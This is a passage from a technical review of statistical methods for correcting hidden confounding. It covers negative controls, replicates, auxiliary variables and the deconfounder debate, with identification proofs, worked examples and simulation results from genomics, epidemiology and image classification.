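In the linear model, an analyst who knows Z and Γ can subtract ZΓ and keep the treatment effect. In images and embeddings, the effects of the confounder and the treatment often aren't additive. Suppose a microscope in laboratory B doubles every reading. Untreated cells read 10 in laboratory A and 20 in laboratory B, while treated cells read 14 and 28. Subtracting the difference of 10 between the untreated cells lowers the treated reading in laboratory B to 18. The drug still seems to add 8 in laboratory B, twice its effect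 in laboratory A.

Taking logarithms first would solve this problem by turning the doubling into an addition. For a network's embedding, nobody knows in advance which transformation would work, so neuron editing relies on the autoencoder to learn one. Amodio and colleagues learned an edit from photographs of men with black and blond hair, then applied it to women with black hair. Editing the neurons turned the women's hair blond, but making the same kind of edit to principal components did not work.

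Weighting avoids subtraction but has its own difficulty with mixed features. In an example from Puli and colleagues' 2021 paper, the label y is 0 or 1, z is the spurious feature, and the model sees two features:

x₁ = y − z + a lot of noise

x₂ = y + z + very little noise

Weighting the data to make z independent of y doesn't stop a predictor that uses x₂ from depending on z, because x₂ still contains z. Suppose z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 after weighting. Predicting y = 1 whenever x₂ exceeds 0.5 is then correct 69% of the time. But in the test data, z averages −0.9 when y is 1 and +0.9 when y is 0, and the same rule is correct only 35% of the time.

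The sum x₁ + x₂ contains only y and noise, since z cancels out. It predicts the label with 62% accuracy, and that accuracy doesn't change when the relationship between y and z does. Puli and colleagues' full method, NURD, therefore follows the weighting with a search for a representation that, once known, leaves no further improvement in the prediction from adding z. NURD reached 58% on this test, compared with 39% for standard training. The search needs another network to estimate how strongly the representation and the label depend on z. Puli and colleagues also had to restrict the search to keep it from selecting representations made up of z and noise.

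Mixed features also make it harder to check a correction. Makino and colleagues tested for leftover information about the wells with a linear classifier, and they caution that their representation may still contain information that such a classifier cannot detect. For example, suppose two features always have the same sign in cells from one well and opposite signs in cells from another, with positive and negative values equally common. Each feature then has the same average in both wells. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, cannot tell the wells apart, but a network that multiplies the two features can identify the well every time.

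## What can be proved about identifying a hidden factor

Every correction described so far depends on an assumption, such as that the control genes do not respond to the drug, or that a network learns the background before the bird. For several methods, statisticians have worked out exactly which assumptions are enough, and they have proved that some problems cannot be solved without assumptions. Most of these results concern identification, which is about what an analyst could learn from unlimited data, so they establish which problems a larger study cannot solve.

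### What the observed effects leave open

In the linear model, regressing each of p genes on the treatment gives p observed effects, which have mean β + Γα. The residuals give the loadings Γ but contain no information about α or β. To recover the loadings of r hidden factors, Wang and colleagues require at least 2r + 1 genes, and every factor has to affect several of them. For a single factor, three genes with nonzero loadings are enough.

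The p observed effects then have to determine p true effects and the r entries of α, which is r unknowns too many. In the earlier example, three genes had loadings of 1, 2 and 1.5 and observed effects of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.75. Without knowing that genes 1 and 2 are controls, an analyst could accept any of these explanations:

| α | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
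| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.25 |

The rows differ only by multiples of the loadings. In every row, gene 2's effect is twice gene 1's, and gene 3's effect is 1.0 more than 1.5 times gene 1's. The data determine the part of β orthogonal to the loadings but give no information about the part proportional to them.

Wang and colleagues prove that either of two conditions, both based on full rank, closes this gap. A set of genes has loadings of full rank r if no two values of α produce the same false effects on all the genes in the set.

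**Known controls.** This condition requires the analyst to know at least r genes whose true effect is zero, where r is the number of hidden factors, and the loadings of those genes must have rank r. Suppose the two hidden factors are the batch and the time a sample spent in storage. Spike-ins added after storage respond only to the batch, so their loadings have rank 1 however many there are, and the false effect of storage remains undetermined.

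**Sparsity.** The analyst doesn't know which genes have no true effect, but knows that enough of them do. The number of genes that respond to the treatment can be at most

⌊(p − s) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and s is a number, no smaller than r, such that every set of s genes has loadings of full rank r. In the best case s equals r. With 20,000 genes and one hidden factor that affects all of them, up to 9,999 genes may respond. If the factor leaves 8,000 genes untouched, a set has to contain 8,001 genes before it is certain to include an affected one, and the limit drops to 5,999.

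For the proof, suppose two explanations fit the data, one with α₁ and β₁ and the other with α₂ and β₂. Both must reproduce the observed effects, so β₁ + Γα₁ = β₂ + Γα₂. Under sparsity, each explanation has at most (p − s)/2 responding genes, so together they have at most p − s, which leaves at least s genes that respond in neither. For those genes the equation reduces to Γα₁ = Γα₂. Their loadings have full rank, so α₁ = α₂, and therefore β₁ = β₂. With known controls, the argument is the same, except that the analyst already knows which genes have zero effects in both explanations.

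### Outliers as the signal

With one hidden factor, a gene's observed effect divided by its loading equals α if the gene does not respond. Under the sparsity condition, most genes do not respond, so α is the ratio that most genes share. For example, suppose five genes have loadings of 1, 2, 1.5, 1 and 3, and α is 0.5. If only genes 3 and 4 respond, with true effects of 1.0 and −0.2, the five ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 1.17, 0.3 and 0.5, and the three genes that don't respond share the correct value. With five genes, this method is guaranteed to work only if at most two respond. If three responded, each by 0.2 times its loading, their ratios would all be 0.7, and the analyst would mistake 0.7 for α. The analyst would then conclude that those three genes did not respond and that the other two responded in the opposite direction.

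This is a form of robust regression, which fits a line so that a minority of outliers cannot shift it far. Here each gene is a point, its loading is the predictor and its observed effect is the response. The outliers are the genes with a true effect, so the study is looking for the points that most users of robust regression want to ignore. Wang and colleagues point out that the largest number of responders their condition allows, ⌊(p − r)/2⌋, is also the largest number of outliers that any robust regression with p observations and r predictors can withstand.

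To prove that their practical estimator gives valid tests, Wang and colleagues need assumptions beyond those required for identification. They assume that the average size of the true effects, taken over all genes, becomes small compared with the sampling error for a single gene. A drug that changes nearly half of all genes by a large amount could satisfy the identification condition but violate this one. Wang and colleagues also assume that the noise in different genes is independent once the hidden factors are removed. This may not hold for genes that regulate each other.

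Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that in large studies the variance of an estimated effect is multiplied by 1 + ‖α‖², the same factor as when the analyst knows Z, provided that the number of controls also grows or the effects are sparse enough. A small set of controls adds a further term. With one hidden factor and equally noisy genes, this term is the squared loading of the gene divided by the sum of the squared loadings of the controls. For gene 3 in the three-gene example, the term is 1.5² / 5 = 0.45, so the variance is 45% larger than it would be with Z known. Adding eight controls with loadings of 1 reduces the excess to 17%.

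The same theory provides the test for whether α is zero, which showed confounding in all three datasets. The test assumes that the controls are valid, so an analyst can't use it to check them. Controls affected by the treatment can make α look different from zero even when there is no confounding.

### What replicates have to contain

For RUV-III, which combines replicates with control genes, Jiang and colleagues prove that the unwanted variation it removes approaches the true ZΓ, in the sense that the error becomes negligible relative to ZΓ as a whole. Their conditions are:

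1. The number of genes grows without limit, and so does the number of measurements beyond one per sample. Controls remain at least a fixed share of all genes.
2. The loadings behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for controls and other genes.
3. The noise is independent across genes and samples and is not too prone to extreme values.
4. The unwanted variation within sets of replicates grows without limit, and it stays on the same scale as the unwanted variation in the whole study.

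The last condition is the most important one for designing a study, and it applies to each hidden factor separately. Suppose a laboratory splits 20 samples and runs one half of each in batch A and the other in batch B. If the batches are coded as 0 and 1, each half's code differs from its pair's average by 0.5, and the squared differences add up to 40 × 0.25 = 10. With 200 samples they add up to 100. If the laboratory splits the samples after storage, both halves have the same storage time, so the sum for storage time is zero no matter how many samples it splits.

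None of the conditions restricts how strongly the hidden factor is associated with the treatment, so the theorem holds even if the batches and treatments overlap almost completely. This is an advantage over methods that estimate loadings from the residuals of a regression on treatment.

In large datasets, setting the number of factors, k, too low does more harm than setting it too high. If k is smaller than the true number r, the total variation removed falls short of what RUV-III would remove at k = r, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of genes. Some unwanted variation therefore remains no matter how much data the analyst collects. If k is larger than r, the error still becomes negligible as the data grows, even at the largest k that the replicates allow. This also requires the unwanted variation and noise to be on a similar scale in the control genes and the others. Jiang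 and colleagues also show that, in large enough datasets, choosing the k that removes the most variation will almost certainly give a value no smaller than r, but they do not show that it gives r itself.

The theorem also extends to PRPS, where averages of similar samples, called pseudo-samples, stand in for replicates. Each pseudo-sample has to average a limited number of samples, and each sample can contribute to only a limited number of pseudo-samples. The pseudo-samples in a set also need to have approximately the same biology.

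An error that is negligible relative to ZΓ can still be large relative to the treatment effect. If the unwanted variation is a hundred times larger than a drug's effect, a 1% error in estimating that variation is as large as the drug's effect. The theorem also describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a large k is safe in a study with a few dozen replicates.

### Two features with the same statistics

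*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can determine which features of a classifier's training data are core from inputs and labels alone.

Their example has a label y and two features, X₁ and X₂, all of which are either 0 or 1. The two labels are equally common, and the features match the label as follows:

| Features that match the label | Share of examples |
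|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, X₁ matches the label in 75% of examples and X₂ in 85%. Suppose the data come in equal parts from two environments, such as two hospitals, and nobody recorded which example came from where. Two different processes could have produced this table:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
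| **X₂ is spurious:** X₁ matches | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| X₂ matches | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **X₁ is spurious:** X₁ matches | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| X₂ matches | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In one process, X₁ determines the label, apart from random errors, and the label then influences X₂ to a degree that depends on the hospital. The other process swaps X₁ and X₂. In both processes, the two features are independent given the label, so both match it in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples. The shares of examples in which only X₁, only X₂ or neither matches the label are also the same in both processes.

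At a third hospital where the spurious feature matches the label in only 10% of cases, a model that relies on X₂ will be 85% accurate if X₂ is core and 10% accurate if it is spurious. An algorithm that receives only the combined examples has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with colored digits.

The general theorem covers any such mixture of environments in which the spurious features are related to the label. Another process always produces exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but treats at least one of those spurious features as core. Collecting more examples from the same mixture therefore doesn't help tell the two processes apart.

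Methods such as JTT can still succeed, but the theorem implies that their success depends on something besides the data, such as a first model that relies on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues point out that some methods that cluster the data depend instead on the spurious features differing more between clusters than the core features do.

In the example, a model trained the standard way would follow X₂ whenever the features disagree, because X₂ is right more often. JTT's error set would then contain the 15% of examples where X₂ doesn't match the label, and giving them extra weight would push the final model toward X₁. This is the right correction if X₂ is spurious, but if X₂ is core, it harms a model that already relied on the right feature.

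### What an auxiliary variable adds

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, relies on an extra variable recorded with each example, such as the date or place where someone took a photograph. This auxiliary variable doesn't have to be a record of the environments, but it has to contain some information about them. (They call it Z, the letter used here for the hidden factor.) The method works as follows:

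1. A small network divides the examples among K environments using only the auxiliary variable.
2. For a candidate set of features, train one classifier on all the examples and a separate classifier for each environment.
3. Compute a penalty, the total amount by which the separate classifiers achieve a lower loss than the shared one.
4. Adjust the division into environments to make the penalty as large as possible. Choose the features that minimize the shared classifier's loss plus λ times the penalty.

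Suppose X₂ is spurious in the example and the two environments are two years. A classifier that uses X₂ should be 80% confident in it in one year and 90% confident in the other, so a separate classifier for each year does better than a shared one. Separate classifiers have no advantage if the model uses only X₁. But even when the model uses both features, the advantage is small. The penalty is about 0.0085, while dropping X₂ raises the average loss by 0.21, so the method drops X₂ only if λ is above about 24.

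Lin and colleagues prove that the method can find the core features if the auxiliary variable meets two conditions. Let H(y | features) be the lowest average loss a classifier using those features can achieve.

**Core features stay stable.** For every way of dividing the data by the auxiliary variable,

H(y | core, environment) = H(y | core)

so knowing the environment does not help to predict the label once the core features are known.

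**Spurious features change.** For every spurious feature, at least one such division makes H(y | feature, environment) clearly lower than H(y | feature).

They also prove that the method needs both conditions. The penalty can make it discard a core feature if that feature's relation to the label changes with the auxiliary variable. The method also keeps any spurious feature whose relation to the label never changes, because the feature improves predictions and incurs no penalty. The two conditions closely resemble those for a good negative control.

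An auxiliary variable that directly affects the label violates the stability condition. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem when they classified land cover, such as grassland, from satellite data. They trained models on data from other continents and tested them on Africa, where standard training was 58.3% accurate. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable, but only 62.5% with climate, which also helps predict the vegetation. An auxiliary variable can also contain too little information. When the task was to detect smiles and gender was the spurious feature, ZIN's lowest accuracy across the test environments was 47.6% with one annotation (whether the person looked young, for instance), the same as for standard training. It rose to 67.3% with seven annotations. A method that had the gender labels reached 75.0%.

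Nobody can construct an auxiliary variable from the inputs and labels alone. Suppose an algorithm creates two environments, one containing every example in which X₁ matches the label and the other containing the rest. X₁ then always matches the label in the first environment and never in the second, so it looks unstable even if it is core. An algorithm can do the same to any feature that sometimes fails to match the label. Lin and colleagues prove that divisions with this much freedom violate the stability condition, and they include EIIL's divisions because EIIL assigns each example separately.

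These proofs apply to a model that chooses among separate features, and an extension covers linear combinations of features. They also assume that every feature contains some information about the label that the others lack. Lin and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for a deep network that builds its own features from pixels.

### A pair of negative controls

The genomic theorems assume that the hidden factor's effects add up linearly. Epidemiologists, who often study a single outcome such as hospital admission, can avoid this assumption if they have two kinds of negative control. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (Shi, Miao and colleagues, 2018) defines a negative control outcome as one that the treatment does not affect, and a negative control exposure as one that does not affect the outcome of interest. In a study of whether flu vaccination prevents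 flu admissions, injury admissions can serve as the control outcome. The vaccine doesn't prevent injuries, but people who look after their health may be both more likely to get vaccinated and less likely to get hurt. In research on a mother's exposures during pregnancy, the father's exposure can serve as the control exposure.

Suppose half the population is careful and half is not, and nobody recorded who is in which half. The control exposure is a cancer screening test, which has no effect on flu. Careful people have a 2% risk of an injury admission, and the others have a 6% risk. For flu, careful people have a 1% risk if vaccinated and 2% if not, while the others have 3% and 8%. The flu rate would be 2% if everyone were vaccinated and 5% if nobody were, so the true benefit is 3 percentage points.

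| | Careful (unrecorded) | Injury admissions | Flu admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated, screened | 90% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Vaccinated, not screened | 60% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Unvaccinated, screened | 40% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Unvaccinated, not screened | 10% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Whole population | 50% | 4.0% | |

If two-thirds of vaccinated people and one-third of unvaccinated people had the screening test, the flu rate is 1.4% among the vaccinated and 6.8% among the unvaccinated, so the vaccine appears to lower the rate by 5.4 percentage points. Adjusting for screening in the usual way reduces this estimate only to 5.0 points, because screening is an imperfect sign of who is careful.

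The two controls together give the right answer without using the column that records who is careful. Among vaccinated people, those who weren't screened have 1.2 points more injuries and 0.6 points more flu, so each point of injury goes with half a point of flu. A vaccinated group as careful as the whole population would have an injury rate of 4.0%, which is 0.4 points higher than the rate among unscreened vaccinated people. Its flu rate would therefore be 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0%. Among unvaccinated people, each point of injury goes with 1.5 points of flu, so lowering the injury rate from 4.4% to 4.0% gives a flu rate of 5.6 − 0.6 = 5.0%. The difference between the two flu rates is 3 points, which is the true effect.

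Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove the general version. Write C for the control exposure and D for the control outcome. The probability of outcome y if everyone received treatment x is

P(y | do(x)) = P(y | C, x) P(D | C, x)⁻¹ P(D)

where the first and last terms are lists of probabilities, and the middle term is the inverse of a table that shows how D depends on C among people with treatment x. Multiplying by this inverse performs the same extrapolation as in the example. An earlier method needed to recover how accurately a control reflects the hidden factor, and this formula doesn't.

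The formula requires that:

- the hidden factor accounts for any association of the control outcome with the treatment and the control exposure;
- among people with the same treatment, the hidden factor accounts for any association between the control exposure and the outcome of interest;
- the table of D against C has an inverse for every treatment; and
- each control has at least as many categories as the hidden factor.

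The data can show whether the table has an inverse. In the example, this means that injury rates differ between screened and unscreened people in both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated group. But if there were three types of people instead of two, the two-by-two tables could still have inverses and the answer would generally be wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend controls with many possible values for this reason, and stress that choosing valid ones requires reliable knowledge of the subject. When there is only one control, or a control has too few categories, Miao and colleagues can sometimes still test whether the treatment has any effect, without estimating its size.

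If the hidden factor varies continuously, the inverse becomes an integral equation, and a condition called completeness replaces the requirement that an inverse exist. Completeness roughly means that any variation in the hidden factor shows up in the control. As Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, nobody can test completeness without restricting the form of the model. More recently, *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) addresses how to find valid controls when there may be several hidden confounders, and *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) extends paired controls to effects that act through particular causal pathways.

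### The deconfounder debate

Some studies have many possible causes and one outcome, such as thousands of DNA variants and a disease. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) proposed estimating the confounder in such studies from the causes alone. The method, called the deconfounder, fits a factor model, which explains the correlations among the causes by a few hidden factors. It then adjusts for those factors when estimating how the causes affect the outcome. Wang and Blei reasoned that a confounder shared by several causes makes them correlated, so a model that accounts for all the correlations must have captured that confounder. They argued that the method needs weaker assumptions than standard methods and that researchers can check the model's fit.

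*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples. In the first, every relationship is linear. The correlations among the causes show how the hidden factor affects them relative to one another, but not how strongly it affects the outcome. Regressing the outcome on the causes therefore gives the true effects plus an unknown multiple of a known pattern, as in β + Γα. In a numerical example, effects ranging from the wrong sign to almost twice the true size fitted the data equally well. Adding more causes didn't narrow the range, because D'Amour let the individual effects shrink as the number of causes grew.

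In his second counterexample, the factor model is fully known and all the variables are binary. Suppose 60% of the population has the hidden factor. Among people with a certain combination of causes, 30% have the factor and 40% have the outcome, but the overlap between these two groups is unknown. If they don't overlap at all, the outcome rate is 0% for people with the factor and 57% for the rest. Giving everyone this combination of causes would then produce an overall rate of 0.4 × 57% = 23%, since 40% of the population lacks the factor. If everyone with the factor also has the outcome, the rates are 100% and 14%, and the overall rate would be 66%. The data are consistent with any overall rate from 23% to 66%.

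D'Amour proves that, in general, if nothing restricts how the outcome depends on the causes and the hidden factor, either there is no confounding or the data do not identify the effects. In his simulation of 15,000 observations, a weak penalty of a kind modelers often add without much thought could move the estimate anywhere in the range. When he added two negative controls, the penalty made almost no difference.

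*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) gives an example with two independent causes, each present with probability one half. People have a high underlying risk, apart from any effect of the causes, when exactly one cause is present. Because the causes are uncorrelated, a factor model finds nothing to correct. Each cause alone is also unrelated to the underlying risk, but the two together determine it completely, so the confounding is as strong as it could be.

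Wang and Blei defended the method in a reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). They listed the method's requirements, including that no hidden confounder affects only one cause and that the causes do not affect each other. The first requirement is hard to check. Imai and Jiang point out in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) that several confounders, each affecting one cause, can be redescribed as one confounder that affects all of those causes. In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020), Wang and Blei restated the assumptions and argued that the counterexamples do not satisfy them.

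Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions were enough to control for confounding. But under these assumptions the causes determine the hidden factor exactly, so some quantities in the original theorems make no sense. One example is the average outcome for a given set of causes and a given value of the factor, because most such combinations cannot occur. When a factor is this easy to recover because there are very many causes, its confounding of each cause may also vanish. In that case, according to Miao and colleagues' summary of later work, an ordinary regression that ignores the factor does at least as well.

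The positive results that came out of the debate again rely on outside knowledge. Miao and colleagues restrict how the hidden factors relate to the causes, but not how the outcome depends on either. They then prove identification if the number of confounded causes that affect the outcome is at most half the difference between the number of confounded causes and the number of hidden factors. This is the counterpart of Wang and colleagues' sparsity limit for genes. Alternatively, when there is one hidden factor, a single auxiliary variable with no direct effect on the outcome can be enough. Wang and Blei's *Multiple Causes* (2019) also moves in this direction, using some of the causes as proxies to help identify the effects of others.

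### When the factor and the target never come apart

Perfect confounding occurs when the hidden factor has one value for every treated sample and another for every untreated one. In the linear model, precision falls gradually as the data approach this limit. On Wang and colleagues' scale, the variance factor 1 + α² equals 1 / (1 − c²) for one hidden factor, where c is its correlation with the treatment. With 100 samples, adjusting for the factor gives an estimate as precise as one from 64 unconfounded samples at a correlation of 0.6, 19 at 0.9, and 2 at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, the variance is infinite. Wang and colleagues' model excludes this case because it assumes that part of the hidden factor Z varies independently of the treatment X.

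Control genes cannot separate the effect of the day from the effect of the treatment if a laboratory runs all its treated samples on one day and all its untreated samples on another. They show how much the day changed the controls, but every other gene has its own loading, which cannot be estimated because the day never varies separately from the treatment. RUV-4 estimates loadings from residuals, but regressing out the treatment also removes the day's effect from them. RUV-2 can estimate Z from the controls, but its regression then has two columns with the same information. The remedy, as before, is to run some samples on both days.

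Without controls or replicates, perfect confounding may be undetectable. Control genes that shift with the treatment would at least be a sign of it.

Paired negative controls fail more visibly. If every vaccinated person were careful, screened and unscreened vaccinated people would have the same injury rate, and the table would have no inverse. The analyst would know that the method had failed, but not whether the cause was perfect confounding or a useless control.

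In such cases, the data are consistent with a range of answers. D'Amour considers a yes-or-no factor that 30% of the population has. If a combination of causes occurs only in people without the factor, the data contain no information about how that combination would affect the 30% who have it. Their outcome rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the rate for the whole population is uncertain by 30 percentage points.

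If every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, a classifier's training data would be perfectly confounded. A rule based on the background and one based on the bird would give the same answer for every training image, so no choice of weights could favor one over the other. Separating them would require different images or some knowledge of what the background looks like without the bird.

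### Assumptions and whether the data can test them

Some assumptions leave evidence in the data when they fail, but the most important part of each one usually has to come from knowledge of the subject.

| Family | Main assumption | Example of a violation | Can the data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control genes (RUV-2, RUV-4) | The controls do not respond to the treatment, and every hidden factor affects them | A drug changes a housekeeping gene | Partly: controls may disagree about α, but not if they respond in proportion to their loadings |
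| Sparse effects | Fewer than about half the genes respond | A drug changes most genes | Only if no value of α leaves enough genes with zero effect |
| Replicates (RUV-III, PRPS) | Every hidden factor varies within replicate sets, replicates share the same biology, and the control genes are valid | A technician splits the samples after storage | Not from the replicates, whose differences contain no trace of the factor |
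| A first model's errors (JTT, LfF, EIIL) | The first model relies on the spurious feature | It has learned the bird's shape | No, unless some group labels or other outside information are available |
| Groups in a representation (GEORGE, NSF, CHORD) | The spurious feature separates images within a class | Pose or lighting separates them more | No, unless someone inspects the groups or labels some images |
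| Corrupted inputs and image borders | The control contains the spurious feature but no core feature | A beak fits inside one patch | No, unless someone recorded the spurious feature |
| Auxiliary variable (ZIN) | Core features stay stable across its values, and spurious ones change | Climate directly affects land cover | No, unless the analyst knows which features are core |
| Paired negative controls | The controls have no forbidden direct effects and have enough categories | Screening leads doctors to treat flu earlier | Partly: the data show whether the controls are related, but generally not why |
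| Factor model of many causes (deconfounder) | The factors capture all confounding, and the form of the outcome model is known | A hidden confounder affects only one cause | No: a good fit to the causes does not rule it out |

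## Experiments on data where researchers built in the answer

The proofs show what a method can do when its assumptions hold exactly and the data are unlimited. To find out what happens with a few dozen samples, or when an assumption fails, researchers build datasets in which they know which genes respond or which feature is core, and count each method's mistakes. Because the researchers also decide whether the assumptions hold, these experiments can show how many more mistakes a method makes when an assumption fails, but not how often assumptions fail in real data.

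### Random labels on real muscle samples

Gerard and Stephens used a made-up treatment but real unwanted variation. They took muscle samples from the Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) project, a public collection of gene-activity data from human tissues. For each trial they picked 6, 10, 20 or 40 samples at random, kept the 1,000 most active genes, and labeled a random half of the samples as treated. Genes can't respond to a random label, so any apparent effect at this stage is false.

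False effects appeared even when the groups were random. In a preliminary demonstration, researchers split 20 GTEx samples into two random groups of ten and tested every gene. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were far from even in all three splits shown. Random assignment balances a hidden factor only on average. In a single split of 20 samples, the correlation between the group label and a hidden factor is typically about 0.23 in either direction. All the genes share the same split, so this chance correlation distorts the test result for every gene that the factor affects.

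They then added real effects by thinning the counts. To halve a gene's activity in the treated samples, for example, they kept each of its sequence reads there with probability one-half. To raise a gene's activity, they thinned its reads in the untreated samples instead. They altered 0%, 10% or 50% of the genes, with a typical effect of about 1.7-fold, and gave each method 10 or 100 unaltered genes as controls.

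The comparison included ordinary regression on the treatment label, RUV-2, RUV-4, Wang and colleagues' version of RUV-4, and the researchers' own RUVB. It also included RUV3, which counts as both RUV-2 and RUV-4 and differs from RUV-III. Combining these methods with different ways of calculating standard errors gave 46 procedures.

Gerard and Stephens first measured how well each procedure ranked the genes, using the probability that a responding gene ranks above one that does not respond. Every correction method consistently beat ordinary regression. The gain was smaller with three samples per group, probably because so few samples give a poor estimate of the hidden factors. RUVB had the best average score. With few controls, RUV-4 scored lower than RUVB in large samples, and RUV-2 scored lower in small ones. The best versions of each method differed only slightly, and the choice of standard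 error often mattered as much as the choice of method.

To decide how many of the top-ranked genes to believe, an analyst needs accurate error margins, so that a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect for about 95% of genes. Every family of methods except RUV-4 had versions whose intervals contained the true effect for 94% to 97% of genes in the median dataset. But this percentage varied widely between datasets, and in many it was far below 95%. An analyst has only one dataset and can't tell whether it is one of these. Larger samples and more controls reduced the variation.

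Two common methods correct the standard errors. One uses the control genes, whose estimated effects should be about as large as their standard errors. If they are typically 1.5 times as large, the analyst multiplies every gene's standard error by 1.5. This worked well with many samples and 100 controls. With 10 controls the intervals were often too narrow, and more so as the sample size increased. The other method measures the spread of the test statistics across all genes, on the assumption that most genes do not respond. Real effects widen this spread, so the intervals usually became too wide, which prevents false discoveries but also hides real effects.

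Gerard and Stephens call their simulations a "best-case" scenario for two reasons. First, random labels produce confounding only by chance. The typical correlation is about 0.16 in a sample of 40, compared with 0.6 in the laboratory whose batch B held 80% of the treated samples. Second, the controls were perfect, because the researchers knew which genes they had not altered. The improvement in ranking might disappear with worse controls or stronger confounding. The unreliable error margins are more worrying, since they appeared even under these favorable conditions.

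### Thirty controls and strong confounding

Wang and colleagues generated all their data from the linear model, which let them make the confounding much stronger. The hidden factors accounted for half of the variance in the treatment. Each dataset had 5,000 genes, 100 or 500 samples, and two or ten hidden factors, and 5% of the genes responded to the treatment. The researchers supplied 30 controls to the methods that needed them, about the number of spike-ins in many microarray experiments. They gave every method the correct number of factors.

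Regression on the treatment alone and SVA both produced far too many false positives. SVA's 100 most significant genes included more true responders than the regression's, but far fewer than the other methods'. This fits the expectation that SVA performs poorly when the hidden factors are closely related to the treatment.

RUV-4 also far exceeded its intended error rates. Its standard errors leave out the variance added by estimating α with so few controls. Suppose there are ten factors, the genes are equally noisy, and their loadings resemble independent draws from a bell curve. The uncertainty in α then increases the variance of a typical estimated effect by about half. A test that ignores this will flag about 11% of the genes that don't respond instead of the intended 5%, which means roughly 540 false positives instead of 240, when only 250 genes do respond.

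Wang and colleagues derived a correction that adds the missing variance. It brought both the false positives and the share of false discoveries back to their intended levels, but it also caused some real effects to be missed. It worked less well on the GTEx data, where Gerard and Stephens found that it often made the intervals too wide when there were few controls. The correction comes from the linear model, which generated the first set of data but not the unwanted variation in the GTEx data.

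Methods that assume sparse effects instead of known controls had accurate error rates with 500 samples, but with 100 samples their p-values were slightly too small. Rescaling the test statistics by their overall spread fixed this and reduced power only slightly, perhaps because just 5% of the genes responded, too few to affect the spread much.

### Too few factors and too many

Wang and colleagues gave every method the correct number of hidden factors, which a real analyst has to guess. Jiang and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess matters for RUV-III. They simulated data with three equally strong factors and ran the method with k, the assumed number of factors, set to 3, 10 or the largest value the replicates allow, which rises from 12 in the smallest datasets to several hundred in the largest. They generated 100 datasets at each size, from 16 measurements of 256 genes to 512 measurements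 of 262,144 genes, and computed the error in the estimated unwanted variation as a fraction of the true unwanted variation.

When one gene in eight was a control, the error shrank toward zero at every setting of k except 1 and 2, and those exceptions agree with the theory. At the other settings, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so four times as many measurements halved it. In large datasets, even the maximum k did almost no harm.

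Jiang and colleagues also tested cases outside their theorem, in which the share of controls shrank as the datasets grew. The most extreme case had only two controls per measurement, or 1,024 controls among the 262,144 genes. With the correct k, having fewer controls made almost no difference. With the maximum k, the error was larger and shrank more slowly, though it still seemed to approach zero. A generous k is therefore safest for an analyst with many controls. With few controls, the choice needs more care, although it seemed to have only a modest effect in the small simulated datasets.

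They repeated the test with noise that produced more extreme values, and with pseudo-replicates instead of real ones while the unwanted variation drifted over time. The error still shrank at the same rate. But in all these simulations the controls were valid and the replicates shared the same biology, so the simulations tested the choice of k and not the quality of the controls or replicates.

### Colored digits with the roles reversed

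In one machine-learning experiment, Lin and colleagues swapped which feature was core and which was spurious without changing the statistics of the training data. They based the experiment on their two-hospital example and kept its percentages. The shape of a handwritten digit matches the label in 75% of the training images, and its color, red or green, matches in 85%. Shape is the core feature in the usual version, Colored MNIST, and color is the core feature in the reversed version, MCOLOR. In the test images, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

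| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Invariant learning with the true environments | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Standard training on the core feature alone | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

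As expected, standard training relied mainly on color in both Colored MNIST, where color is the confounder, and MCOLOR, where color is the feature the model should use. EIIL, which infers environments from the weaknesses of a reference model, shifted the final model from color to shape on both. It scored 53 points higher than standard training on the Colored MNIST test set and 62 points lower on the MCOLOR test set.

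Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to images that are hard for a deliberately biased network, scored well on MCOLOR, where EIIL scored badly. That score reflects how little LfF changed the model and doesn't show that it found the core feature. Compared with standard training, LfF gained 7 points on Colored MNIST and lost 6 on MCOLOR, so it too moved away from color in both cases, but not very far.

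The training accuracy of these two methods gave little warning of poor test accuracy. Between the two versions, it differed by 0.1 points for LfF and 1.5 for EIIL, while their test accuracies differed by about 50 points. Only the method given the true environments behaved differently on the two training sets, and it did well on both tests.

### When the two features are almost equally good

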